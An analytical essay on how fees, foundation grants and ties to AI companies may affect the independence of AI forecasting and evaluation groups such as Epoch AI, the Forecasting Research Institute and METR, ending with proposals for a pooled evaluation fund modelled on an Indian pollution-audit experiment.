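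Epoch's funders and clients barely punished it. Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million three months after the apology, and Epoch lists evaluations for xAI and Google DeepMind in the same year. Mathematicians also kept contributing. About thirty went to Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems for Tier 4, and a year later five hundred met in five cities to propose unsolved ones. Some clients may have stayed away without saying so. But the argument that having many clients keeps a group honest depends on a good share of them leaving after a scandal, and hardly any seem to have left after this one. Altering a score would be a much worse offence than hiding a sponsor, and might lose Epoch far more support.

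## Does paid work shift the research agenda toward what sells?

It is hard to know whether OpenAI's money changed which questions Epoch AI studied, and this is true of paid research in general. If a client distorts a result, other researchers can find the error by repeating the work, but they have no report to check when a question goes unstudied because nobody paid for it. A group can publish only sound studies and still neglect questions its clients don't need answered.

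The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) describes an extreme case, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which five tobacco companies funded. Most of its projects were peer reviewed and covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, but none of these focused on secondhand smoke. The center also funded studies of secondhand smoke without peer review, and those appeared in court cases instead of journals. Reviewing the carpet studies individually might not have revealed any problem with how the center chose its topics.

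Asking researchers may not settle this either. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether industry ties skew academic agendas. Those studies relied on surveys, interviews and case studies, and researchers may not notice what influences their choice of topic.

### What sponsors choose to study

*Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) summarises a 2018 scoping review (a survey of the existing research) by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, which found 36 studies on how companies influence research agendas. Nineteen of the studies showed that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell. For example, food companies fund more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product, than on whole diets.

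Another seven studies drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which showed that companies had promoted research that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. The last ten looked at researchers' experiences. Industry-funded researchers tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Views on whether industry should help set the agenda mostly depended on whether researchers accepted its money.

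The nineteen studies of research topics show what companies pay for, but not whether scientists gave up other research to do the funded work. If a food company funds one more study of vitamins, the public loses only if the scientists would otherwise have studied something more useful.

Blandinières and Pellens came closer to testing this in *Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda* (2021), using a survey of 1,331 German professors in science, engineering and medicine. Professors who got ten percentage points more of their funding from industry were 4% more likely to choose topics partly for their potential for knowledge transfer. They were also less likely to choose a topic because it interested other scientists.

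The shift was modest, though. Of the professors who cared about knowledge transfer, 83% wanted to contribute to scientific discussion, compared with 85% of the whole sample. Companies may also have picked professors whose interests were already practical.

### What Epoch's clients have ordered

More than half of the seventeen projects on Epoch AI's client list are benchmarks or evaluations, mostly in mathematics. The last column of this table gives invented examples of related questions that have no obvious buyer, either because the people who would benefit are too scattered to commission a report or because the organisations with money might prefer not to know the answer.

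| Subject | Pieces of work | Clients | Related question with no obvious buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks and evaluations | 6 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | How often do AI companies' announced scores fail to hold up in outside tests? |
| Coding benchmarks and evaluations | 2 | Blitzy, METR | What happens to programmers who lose their jobs to AI? |
| Benchmark pilot, subject not stated | 1 | Anthropic | – |
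| Electricity for AI training | 1 | EPRI | Do households near data centers pay more for power? |
| Chips | 1 | ARIA | How do poor countries manage without enough chips? |
| Trends in reinforcement learning | 1 | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | How well have past forecasts of AI trends held up? |
| Other joint reports | 2 | AI Index, Google DeepMind | What would a slump in AI investment do to pensions? |
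| Consultations | 3 | Bridgewater, EU AI Office, UK science ministry | – |

Epoch works on questions that no client on the list paid for. In 2025, for example, it released GATE, a model of how automation could affect the whole economy. Grants therefore seem to leave it some room to follow its own interests.

Epoch AI also shifted toward shorter publications in 2025. It counted 14 reports and papers, 30% fewer than in 2024, even though its spending rose by 70%. Data insights, which are short analyses built around one chart, rose 2.7-fold to 38, and newsletter issues rose tenfold to 40.

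Paid projects may have crowded out some independent research. At least three of the year's reports had a paying client, which probably leaves eleven or fewer without one. But clients mostly buy benchmarks and long reports, so a group chasing fees would have little reason to switch to free charts and newsletters. Epoch says it switched because AI was developing faster and its readers are busy. By June 2025 it had also lost four employees, including a co-founder, to a new company, Mechanize. With one year's figures and no similar group for comparison, nobody can say how much each of these factors mattered.

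In January 2026 Epoch listed three studies it was ready to start once somebody paid for them. They would examine how fast the cost of running AI models will fall, whether training data will run short, and who is adopting AI and for what. Each would take about three months.

This list shows that some research is delayed until it is funded, but not that clients decide what gets done. Epoch would have accepted a donor's money as readily as a client's. Its general plans for 2026 also included work on training data and on business adoption of AI. Since the list was part of a fundraising appeal, Epoch presumably chose ideas that somebody might want to fund, such as the study of running costs, which an investor would probably pay for. It probably left off questions that had no buyer.

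### Do fees pay for public research?

Epoch AI's director has argued that paid work improves the research agenda. Epoch says partnerships subsidise its public research, help it find more urgent and relevant projects, and bring feedback from experts. It worked with EPRI partly to make its estimates of energy demand more accurate, and its Capabilities Index came partly from a paid project. Without clients, a research group may study whatever its staff find interesting and never learn which numbers a power company needs for its plans.

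Grants have biases too. Blandinières and Pellens cite research showing that competitive science funding tends to disfavour novel ideas, and that practical problems in industry have inspired new lines of research.

A client's willingness to pay is good evidence that an answer matters to someone, but it reflects wealth as well as need. A hedge fund can easily outbid a school system that wants to know which skills to teach.

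The subsidy depends on the price of a contract and the staff time it takes. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, so one person's work for a month cost about

$5,000,000 / (21 × 12) ≈ $20,000,

including overheads. Suppose a client orders a three-month study that needs two researchers. It takes six person-months and costs Epoch about $120,000.

British government contracts indicate what consultants charge. DSIT, the science ministry and one of Epoch's clients, paid McKinsey £204,000 (about $255,000) under a contract of less than two months to model Britain's supply of and demand for AI computing (DSIT, 2025). In December 2025 DSIT agreed to pay £214,422.50 for nearly four months of research on how to measure the benefits of investing in AI computing. A fee of $250,000 is therefore plausible for a study of this kind, but the only Epoch fee in public records was $100,000.

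| Contract | Person-months the fee pays for | Person-months the contract takes | Change in time for other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000, finished on time | 12.5 | 6 | +6.5 |
| $250,000, but the work overruns | 12.5 | 14 | −1.5 |
| $100,000, finished on time | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| $250,000, but the group can spend only 40% of it on extra staff | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| $250,000, for a study the group would have done anyway | 12.5 | 0 extra | +12.5 |

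If Epoch charges what a consultant would, a well-run contract covers the cost of the study and about the same amount of additional research. Epoch gains most when a client orders a study that Epoch already planned to do, and such a contract doesn't change its agenda. Epoch says it picks projects it considers important for the future of AI, which should make such contracts more common.

The difficulty of hiring may matter most for Epoch at present. A fee adds to research only once the group has used it to hire good people, and until then the contract takes up existing staff's time. Epoch has reserves and the October 2026 grant, so it is probably shorter of skilled researchers than of money, and another contract could well reduce its public work. The same contract might keep two researchers employed at a group with few grants.

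Evidence from other nonprofits gives some reason to doubt that fees usually leave a surplus. *Should nonprofits seek profits?* (2005), a Harvard Business Review article, reports that few businesses started by nonprofits make money. The finding may apply less to Epoch, because Epoch sells the kind of research it already does, while the article's examples include a children's choir that sold singing telegrams.

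*Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity* (Hottenrott and Thorwarth, 2010) found that, in a sample of 678 German professors, those who got a larger share of their research budget from industry published less in later years. Their publications were also of lower quality, but their patents were more heavily cited. Industry money seems to have moved these professors' effort from public knowledge to practical uses.

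### Private reports

Some of what Epoch AI's clients pay for never reaches the public. Under its standard consultation terms, clients may use the advice only for their own internal business, and each side must protect the other's confidential information. Epoch keeps ownership of the analysis, so these terms don't give clients exclusive rights to a finding. Staff may also reuse general ideas they remember from a consultation, provided they don't identify the client as the source. The public can benefit from this reuse, but readers can't tell whether a newsletter article grew out of a consultation with a hedge fund.

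Epoch's director has written that a few people who work closely with AI hold most of the information about it, while policymakers and journalists get a limited and delayed view. Epoch exists largely to change that. A private briefing for an investor works against that aim on a small scale, because it gives a well-funded organisation better information than the public has.

Secrecy is sometimes unavoidable, for instance when a government wants advice on an unannounced regulation. A private contract can also benefit the public overall. If a consultation takes one person-month and pays for three, two are left for public research. Outsiders can't check whether this happens, since Epoch's report on 2025 gives the number of paid projects but not the staff time they took.

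### Selling to an audience

Forecasters can also shade their forecasts to win attention, even when no client asks them to. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) distinguish intensive users, who follow a forecaster's record closely, from occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time. To attract occasional users, a forecaster has to beat the others now and then, which is impossible if they all make the same forecast.

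In their model, all the forecasters agree on how likely each outcome is. A forecaster who predicts the value *x* can expect to earn

base pay − *s*(μ − *x*)² + *bP* × *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*).

μ is the average outcome that all the forecasters expect, *f*(*x*) is the probability that *x* turns out to be right, and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters who predict it. Those who predict the correct outcome share publicity worth *P*. The employer's rewards for accuracy and publicity are *s* and *b*. Moving away from μ makes a forecast less accurate on average, but the forecaster may share the publicity with fewer people.

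Suppose 100 forecasters agree that there is a 90% chance of growth and a 10% chance of a slump, and their employers care only about publicity, which the forecasters who turn out to be right share equally. If all of them predict growth, each can expect 0.9/100, or 0.9%, of the publicity. One who switches to predicting a slump can expect 10%. Others will follow until ten predict a slump and ninety predict growth, at which point each can expect 1%. Ten forecasters then publicly predict a slump that they privately think is unlikely.

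Laster and colleagues studied 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth made by 129 organisations between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Economists at industrial companies, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. But forecasters showed little tendency to favour outcomes that would suit their own industry.

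Standing out seems to have made forecasts less accurate. Of the 38 organisations with the longest records, only one did better than the average forecast over the whole period, and the independent forecasters had the largest errors. Those forecasters may have had less skill or worse data. But *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) also found signs of strategic bias in surveys of professional forecasters, and none in forecasts made without strategic incentives.

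AI forecasting groups also need attention, whether they are funded by fees or donations. In the same report that appealed to donors, Epoch counted 987,000 website users, more than four times the 2024 figure, and 107 notable mentions in the media and reports. Donors can't easily measure whether a forecast improved a decision, so they may rely on numbers like these. A donor who discovers a group through a striking headline is much like an occasional user in the model.

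The temptation may be stronger in AI than in economics, since nobody can soon check a forecast for 2050. Laster and colleagues also discuss a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which forecasters gain attention from extreme views whether or not they come true, because journalists know whom to call for an optimist or a pessimist. This hypothesis fits long-range AI forecasts better than their main model. In the main model, the biases of many forecasters roughly cancel out, so their average is reliable. Readers of AI forecasts have fewer groups to average, and Epoch's director wrote in 2025 that he knew of no other organisation in its niche.

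On the other hand, many of Epoch's readers use its work heavily. Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put Epoch's numbers into their own models and would have a good chance of noticing errors. A policy researcher said in a testimonial published by Epoch that all camps in Washington trust it and don't suspect it of motivated reasoning. Epoch chose which testimonials to print, but a run of extreme forecasts would endanger that reputation. The Forecasting Research Institute usually reports a panel's median, which leaves it less room to stand out with extreme forecasts, though it can still choose dramatic questions. Epoch's newsletter is probably the most exposed to the temptation to be dramatic, because individual authors sometimes speculate there.

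The evidence from economists suggests that some clients could make a group less dependent on attention. The industrial companies wanted forecasts for planning, and their economists stayed closest to the average forecast, which was very hard to beat. A power company that asks Epoch how much electricity AI will need gives it a similar reason to be accurate, unlike a donor attracted by a headline.

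## What dependence does philanthropic funding create?

A foundation can pay for research that no client would order. For example, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers and found that they consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR lists the trial among the work that donations have supported. A company that sells AI tools would have had little reason to commission it.

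Core funding can also last for years. The $10.08 million award that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) received from Coefficient Giving in February 2025 covers three. Unless its terms are unusual, a forecast that annoyed the foundation in the first year wouldn't affect the money for the next two, while a disappointed client can take its next order elsewhere within weeks. The foundation also hasn't ordered a report, so it has no draft to approve or findings to keep private. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid for FrontierMath, but it lists its foundation grants by date and amount.

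This protection weakens as the grant runs out. Suppose a foundation provides 80% of a group's income, and an unwelcome report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 80%. The expected loss, as a share of income, is

0.80 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.08.

The group would lose just as much if a client that provided 8% of its income were certain to leave. The foundation wouldn't have to threaten anything, or even notice that it had become slightly less enthusiastic.

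### The end of the Forecasting Fund

On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which closed on 30 March. The foundation gave no reason in its public notices. By one forum commenter's count, the fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025. That total is plausible because the award to FRI alone would make up 63% of it.

The announcement came 19 days after the deadline for an open call. According to its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving had planned to spend $8–10 million on AI tools for forecasting and for sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers, and expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. It kept assessing the proposals after the announcement but told applicants that it would probably fund fewer of them. Applicants had written their budgets and project plans for a fund that was about to close, and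 nothing suggests that anyone's findings influenced the decision to close it.

Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. One critic of forecasting grants expected the foundation to spend at least $5 million a year on them in 2026 and 2027, which would be about a third of the 2025 figure.

The move changes who evaluates forecasting projects and by what standard. Under the open call, the foundation was especially interested in global catastrophic risks, but it expected only a minority of projects to address them directly. A tool that helped judges or health officials reason better could have qualified. The staff of an AI fund will presumably evaluate a project by what it does for AI. Another forum commenter welcomed the change, expecting forecasting grants to be more useful if they had to meet the same standard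 as the fund's other grants.

FRI's choice of topics may change little, because most of its funding already goes to AI forecasts or to automating forecasting research. Forecasts on other subjects will probably lose more. FRI is more likely to have difficulty at renewal, because its three-year award runs until about early 2028 and the programme that made it no longer exists. An accurate estimate of AI risk can serve a forecasting fund's purpose equally well whether it is low or high, but a fund for AI risk would matter less if the low estimate were right. The AI risk fund's staff need accurate forecasts to spend their money well, and may be scrupulous about this, but FRI will know the fund's purpose when it applies.

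The foundation had also influenced research before the closure. In the open call, Coefficient Giving described the projects it wanted and limited the scope to avoid encouraging AI with agentic or deceptive potential. Applicants who passed the first stage would develop their proposals in conversation with a grant investigator. Most rejected applicants would get no feedback and would have to guess what the foundation had disliked. None of this changes any findings, but it gives the foundation a say in what researchers study before they begin.

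### A small group's exposure

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which makes software for estimates and forecasts, went into maintenance mode in 2026 after about seven years. Its founder had accepted a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, leaving QURI with no full-time staff. The founder had also felt limited by a small computing budget and had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon.

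The founder didn't blame the closure of the Forecasting Fund, but mentioned it when somebody offered to take over QURI. Raising money had been hard, the founder said, even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million. Most effective altruist funders now concentrated on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The FTX Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund, which had taken an interest in work like QURI's, had both closed fairly quickly.

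QURI had a more varied donor base than FRI, having received money from four institutions and several individuals, but this didn't help much when many potential donors were moving towards the same priorities. QURI was also so small that its research could end if one person took another job. It has enough committed funding to keep its main software running for at least four years.

QURI could not easily replace philanthropic funding with earned revenue. Its founder had considered turning the software into a business, but thought the market was small and that finding a larger one would probably mean changing the product. Focusing on sales would also have hurt QURI's main aim of helping effective altruist researchers.

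### Does forecasting deserve the money?

After the Forecasting Fund closed, a forecaster who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that donors should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on it, with few results that he could see. Donors to animal welfare can point to hens freed from cages, and donors of malaria nets to lives saved, but he knew of hardly any cases in which a forecast had clearly improved an important decision. He suspected that donors kept funding forecasting because it was part of effective altruist culture and an enjoyable game that feels productive.

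If he is right, a foundation and a research group that share a culture may both overrate the group's work, even when its findings aren't slanted. The foundation can then keep giving grants for forecasts that nobody uses. A fee at least shows that somebody wanted the answer enough to buy it.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied in a personal capacity that he shared many of the concerns and was quite uncertain whether forecasting research would achieve enough. But he thought it fairer to compare FRI with Epoch, Our World in Data and policy think tanks, whose benefits are also spread too widely to measure easily.

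Rosenberg's best example was the economic impact of AI, on which governments may soon spend many billions of dollars. Economists greatly influence policy in this area, and some Epoch researchers think most economists are badly mistaken about the near future. FRI records what each group expects, so that policymakers can later see whom to trust. Rosenberg thought this work justified a very small fraction of what foundations and governments spend on AI policy.

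It's hard to think of a client who would pay for a public record of which experts were wrong, so the example is also a good argument for grants. But the example doesn't show that the record will change any decision. Much of Rosenberg's evidence on that point is the confidential material that FRI shares mainly with its funders. The critic replied that anyone whose job depends on forecasting should expect to overrate it. Another commenter thought the organisations receiving the money had the burden of proof.

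The secrecy probably makes FRI more dependent on Coefficient Giving. A foundation that has seen the confidential evidence can decide that FRI is worth another $10 million, while a new donor has only the public material. FRI could share the evidence with a new donor in confidence, but its partners might object, and someone considering a gift of $50,000 is unlikely to go to the trouble. FRI also sets itself targets for prominent citations, which anyone can check, but these measure attention better than improved decisions.

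### When the funder uses the forecasts

Coefficient Giving's own grantmakers often predict how a grant will turn out, to test and refine their judgment. The funder also draws on Epoch's numbers for its AI strategy, so it has good reason to want them to be accurate.

But the foundation has already acted on earlier estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. If it hired staff and made large grants because it expected AI to advance quickly, a forecast of slow progress implies that it misjudged its priorities. It is then in a similar position to an investor who already owns the shares, except that the investor can sell them, while the foundation can't recover grants spent on the wrong problem.

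The forecasters have a stake in the answer too. The sooner and more dangerous AI seems, the more valuable it is to forecast it, so Epoch and FRI would both find it harder to raise money if the subject came to seem dull. FRI's published estimates don't really test whether this affects it. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 is only 2%, as its experts estimated, the expected number of deaths in a world of 8 billion people is at least

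0.02 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 16 million,

which is more than enough to justify a fund for AI risk. A better test would be a forecast that made the fund look unnecessary. Epoch's newsletter article predicting that growth in computing will slow is somewhat better evidence of independence, because it points to a later arrival for advanced AI.

### Boards and social circles

In January 2026 Epoch AI's board had four members: its director Jaime Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Davidson and Cotra had both worked at Open Philanthropy, where they wrote reports on how soon and how fast AI might transform the world. METR, which now lists Cotra among its technical staff, is paying Epoch for a software benchmark. If she is still on the board, one of its four members works for an Epoch client.

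These connections are only weak evidence of influence, because few people know enough about AI forecasting to oversee a group like Epoch, and many of them have worked for the same few organisations. But a board may have to decide whether to resist a funder, and members who used to work for that funder may find its requests more reasonable than someone with no ties to it would.

The forum dispute suggests how small the field is. Two people who defended forecasting disclosed ties to the field. One had a pending application to FRI, and the other worked on a platform for predicting social science results. But Coefficient Giving would also have trouble finding an informed judge of FRI's work who had no connection to the field.

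METR has acknowledged similar ties to the companies it assesses. Some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied. Auditing does set a stricter standard, but applying it to AI evaluation today might rule out many of the people who know how to do the work.

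### The reaction to Mechanize

In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu and three other Epoch employees left to found Mechanize, a company that creates data for training AI to automate work. Some people concerned about AI safety objected publicly. They had seen Epoch's research as a way to help society prepare for AI, but some of the people who produced it were now trying to speed AI up.

Epoch AI said that June that its staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would be good for society, and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral". It would take on projects that might speed up or slow down AI, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding. The director thought it natural for people to leave and act on their own beliefs. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

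Epoch's neutrality helps readers from opposing camps trust it, but can disappoint donors who assumed Epoch shared their worries. A foundation could have asked Epoch to avoid research that helps AI developers, or to stop hiring people who want faster progress. There is no public sign that Coefficient Giving did either, and it gave Epoch three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Epoch may still have become more careful about whom it hires, which outsiders couldn't see.

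### Donors who own AI shares

Some philanthropic money comes from investments in AI. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Bass (2026) alleges that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million in early 2025, and that this stake now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The allegation appears in a polemical social media post that calls for a congressional investigation, so it is weak evidence for the exact amount.

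Bass concludes that METR can't judge Anthropic fairly, because organisations that fund METR would suffer if Anthropic failed. But METR doesn't list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though it does list pooled funds without naming their donors. The argument applies more directly to Epoch and FRI, which get most of their grants from Coefficient Giving. Even for them, a grant from an Anthropic shareholder differs from a payment from Anthropic, because the company doesn't choose who gets the money or see the work first.

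If the $7 billion figure is right, halving Anthropic's value would cost Good Ventures $3.5 billion, about 150 times Epoch's October 2026 grant. Nothing Epoch publishes is likely to change Anthropic's value that much, so the foundation would gain little by pressuring Epoch. A slump in AI is a greater danger, because it would shrink the foundation's wealth just as AI companies and investors were cutting their research budgets. A group with both grants and clients could then lose income from both.

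Two of Epoch's smaller donors also have financial links to AI. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm that bets on AI. It isn't clear what either of them owns now. Their gifts are too small to give them much influence over Epoch, but a donor who trades AI shares has the same mixed motives as an investor client.

### Do foundations change findings?

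There is much less evidence that foundation funding changes research findings than that industry funding does. Studies of drug trials mostly can't show whether it does, because they compare company-funded trials with other trials. Any bias that noncommercial funders shared would be part of the baseline, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

A foundation's influence is also harder to study than a drug company's. Anyone can see which antidepressant a trial favoured and which company makes it, but it is much less obvious which forecast Coefficient Giving would prefer. An early date for advanced AI makes its AI grants look urgent, while a later one gives those grants more time to work. Coefficient Giving has also provided most of Epoch's grants since 2022, so nobody can observe what Epoch would have published without it.

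Complaints about foundations tend to concern research agendas and peer review. In 2008 Arata Kochi, who then led the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained in a memo that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling disagreement among scientists. He wrote that so many leading researchers depended on its money that independent reviewers were getting hard to find. Kochi's own organisation was competing with the foundation for influence over malaria policy, and he did not measure the problem he described. But a researcher looking for an expert to review an AI forecast could easily have the same difficulty.

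The lack of evidence is a poor reason to assume the effect is small. A foundation has no product to sell, so it has less to gain from any one favourable result than a drug company does. But a company's rivals can fund studies that contradict it, whereas few foundations fund AI forecasting on the scale of Coefficient Giving.

### What METR can't buy with donations

METR has gone further than Epoch in avoiding money from the companies it studies. It takes no funding from AI companies and relies almost entirely on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It was previously open to such gifts, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

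The stricter policy hasn't left METR short of money. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR doesn't say how much each gave, so it's unclear what share comes from its largest funder, but it evidently has several large donors. Refusing gifts from employees doesn't remove every financial link, since some of METR's donors work at Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024.

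METR still depends on AI companies for access that donors can't provide. With $71 million, it could probably pay for much of the model use that the companies now give it free, but it can get access to unreleased models and internal records only if the company that owns them agrees. Good relations with other companies don't help, since only Anthropic can let METR examine Anthropic's internal systems.

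METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how this dependence affected a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared their most capable internal models and let METR see the models' raw reasoning. They had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave the study without anyone outside knowing. It could also remove or anonymise any of that information.

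No company had paid METR, but it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies it assessed had influenced both the terms and its own judgment. It offered the option of a silent exit partly for this reason, and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and most careful researchers would drop a claim they couldn't defend. Even so, evaluators rarely admit publicly that their ties to the companies they assess influenced what they published.

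In October 2026 Anthropic offered METR much closer access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. But these employees need Anthropic's offices, computers and permission to do their work, so it's harder to see how they could be operationally independent of it.

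Three weeks later METR published two assessments that show how useful this access is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it thought the models could plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then, which Anthropic had not concluded. METR thus publicly disagreed with a company whose cooperation it needs.

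Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which makes it harder for readers to judge METR's conclusions for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion, and donor funding can't enable METR to publish it.

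## What funding mix and rules would best protect credibility?

A forecasting group's funding mix affects whether the group could survive losing a funder or customer, and how much of its income comes from the companies it assesses. The mix can't secure access to AI companies' models.

### Three ways to raise $5 million

Suppose three groups each spend $5 million a year, about what Epoch AI spent in 2025, and each holds $2.5 million in reserve. All figures for these groups are invented.

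- **One foundation.** A single foundation provides 95% of the income. Fees provide the other 5%, half of it from AI companies that pay for tests of their own models.
- **Mixed.** Four donors provide 60% in core grants, and the largest gives 25%. Ten clients pay 4% each, and three of them are AI companies that pay for tests of their own models.
- **Mostly fees.** Clients provide 90% of the income and small donors the rest. One AI company pays a third of the total for tests of its models, and other AI companies pay another sixth for similar work.

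If a payer leaves and the group keeps spending as before, the reserve lasts for (reserve / annual loss) × 12 months.

| | One foundation | Mixed | Mostly fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's share | 95% | 25% | 33% |
| Annual loss if the largest payer leaves | $4.75 million | $1.25 million | $1.67 million |
| Months the reserve would cover | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Subject-paid share | 2.5% | 12% | 50% |
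| Annual loss if every AI company leaves | $125,000 | $600,000 | $2.5 million |
| Months the reserve would cover | 240 | 50 | 12 |

If each group lost its largest payer, the one funded mostly by fees would survive a year longer than the one funded by the foundation. But half of the fee-funded group's income comes from the companies it assesses. Under the simple model of dilution, it would also have no financial reason to refuse a dishonest request from its largest client.

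The table makes foundation funding look slightly riskier than it is, because grants usually end with more warning than contracts do. If a three-year grant has 18 months left when the foundation decides not to renew it, the group has 24 months of funding, including the six months covered by its reserve. The mixed group would have the same 24 months if its largest donor left without notice.

A larger reserve would also help. The foundation's group needs $4.75 million in reserve to survive for a year at full size without its largest payer, while the mixed group needs only $1.25 million. A foundation that wanted its grantee to be more independent could pay for such a reserve once, instead of waiting for other donors to appear. The group would still want the next grant, but it would have time to look for other funding if it didn't get one.

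The mixed group looks safest overall, but it must find and keep fourteen payers. Its three smaller donors give a total of $1.75 million, somewhat more than Epoch's smaller donors gave in 2025. Its clients pay $2 million, probably more than Epoch earned. A group of that size could plausibly reach this mix within a few years. A group that had grown to spend $10 million a year of one foundation's money would find it much harder.

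### How pollution auditors became more honest

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than the cost of taking all the required samples, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

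Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
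- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year 15 firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

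The experiment tested the four changes as a bundle, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. A plant could bribe an auditor whose official fee was fixed if there were no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more business without random assignment. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment didn't test a fund that polluters pay for.

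AI forecasting groups may learn as much from the failure of the old audit rules as from the success of the new ones. Limits on auditors' clients did little good while plants could pick a lenient auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

### A pooled fund for AI evaluations

AI companies could pay into a common fund that hires evaluators on their behalf. If five companies each committed $2 million a year, the $10 million would cover 40 evaluations and eight repeats by other groups, at $200,000 each, with $400,000 left for administration. The fund would choose an evaluator at random from a list of qualified groups and pay the same fee whatever the result.

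A group could earn $2 million a year from ten such evaluations, and no single company could take the work away. Random assignment would also stop a company from picking a group because it liked the group's earlier findings, a motive that is hard to rule out for *AI in 2030*.

Neither the companies nor the evaluators could credibly run the fund. In Gujarat, the regulator could order plants to accept their assigned auditor. The closest equivalent would be a public body such as the EU AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute, if it had the legal power to assign an evaluator and require access to the model. It would also need to separate this work from its own purchases, since the EU AI Office is already one of Epoch's clients.

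Without such a law, an independent trust could run the fund, with no company or evaluator on its board. Companies would have to pay several years in advance, so that none could stop paying after a bad result. But they could still leave when that period ended, and a voluntary fund couldn't force them to share an unreleased model.

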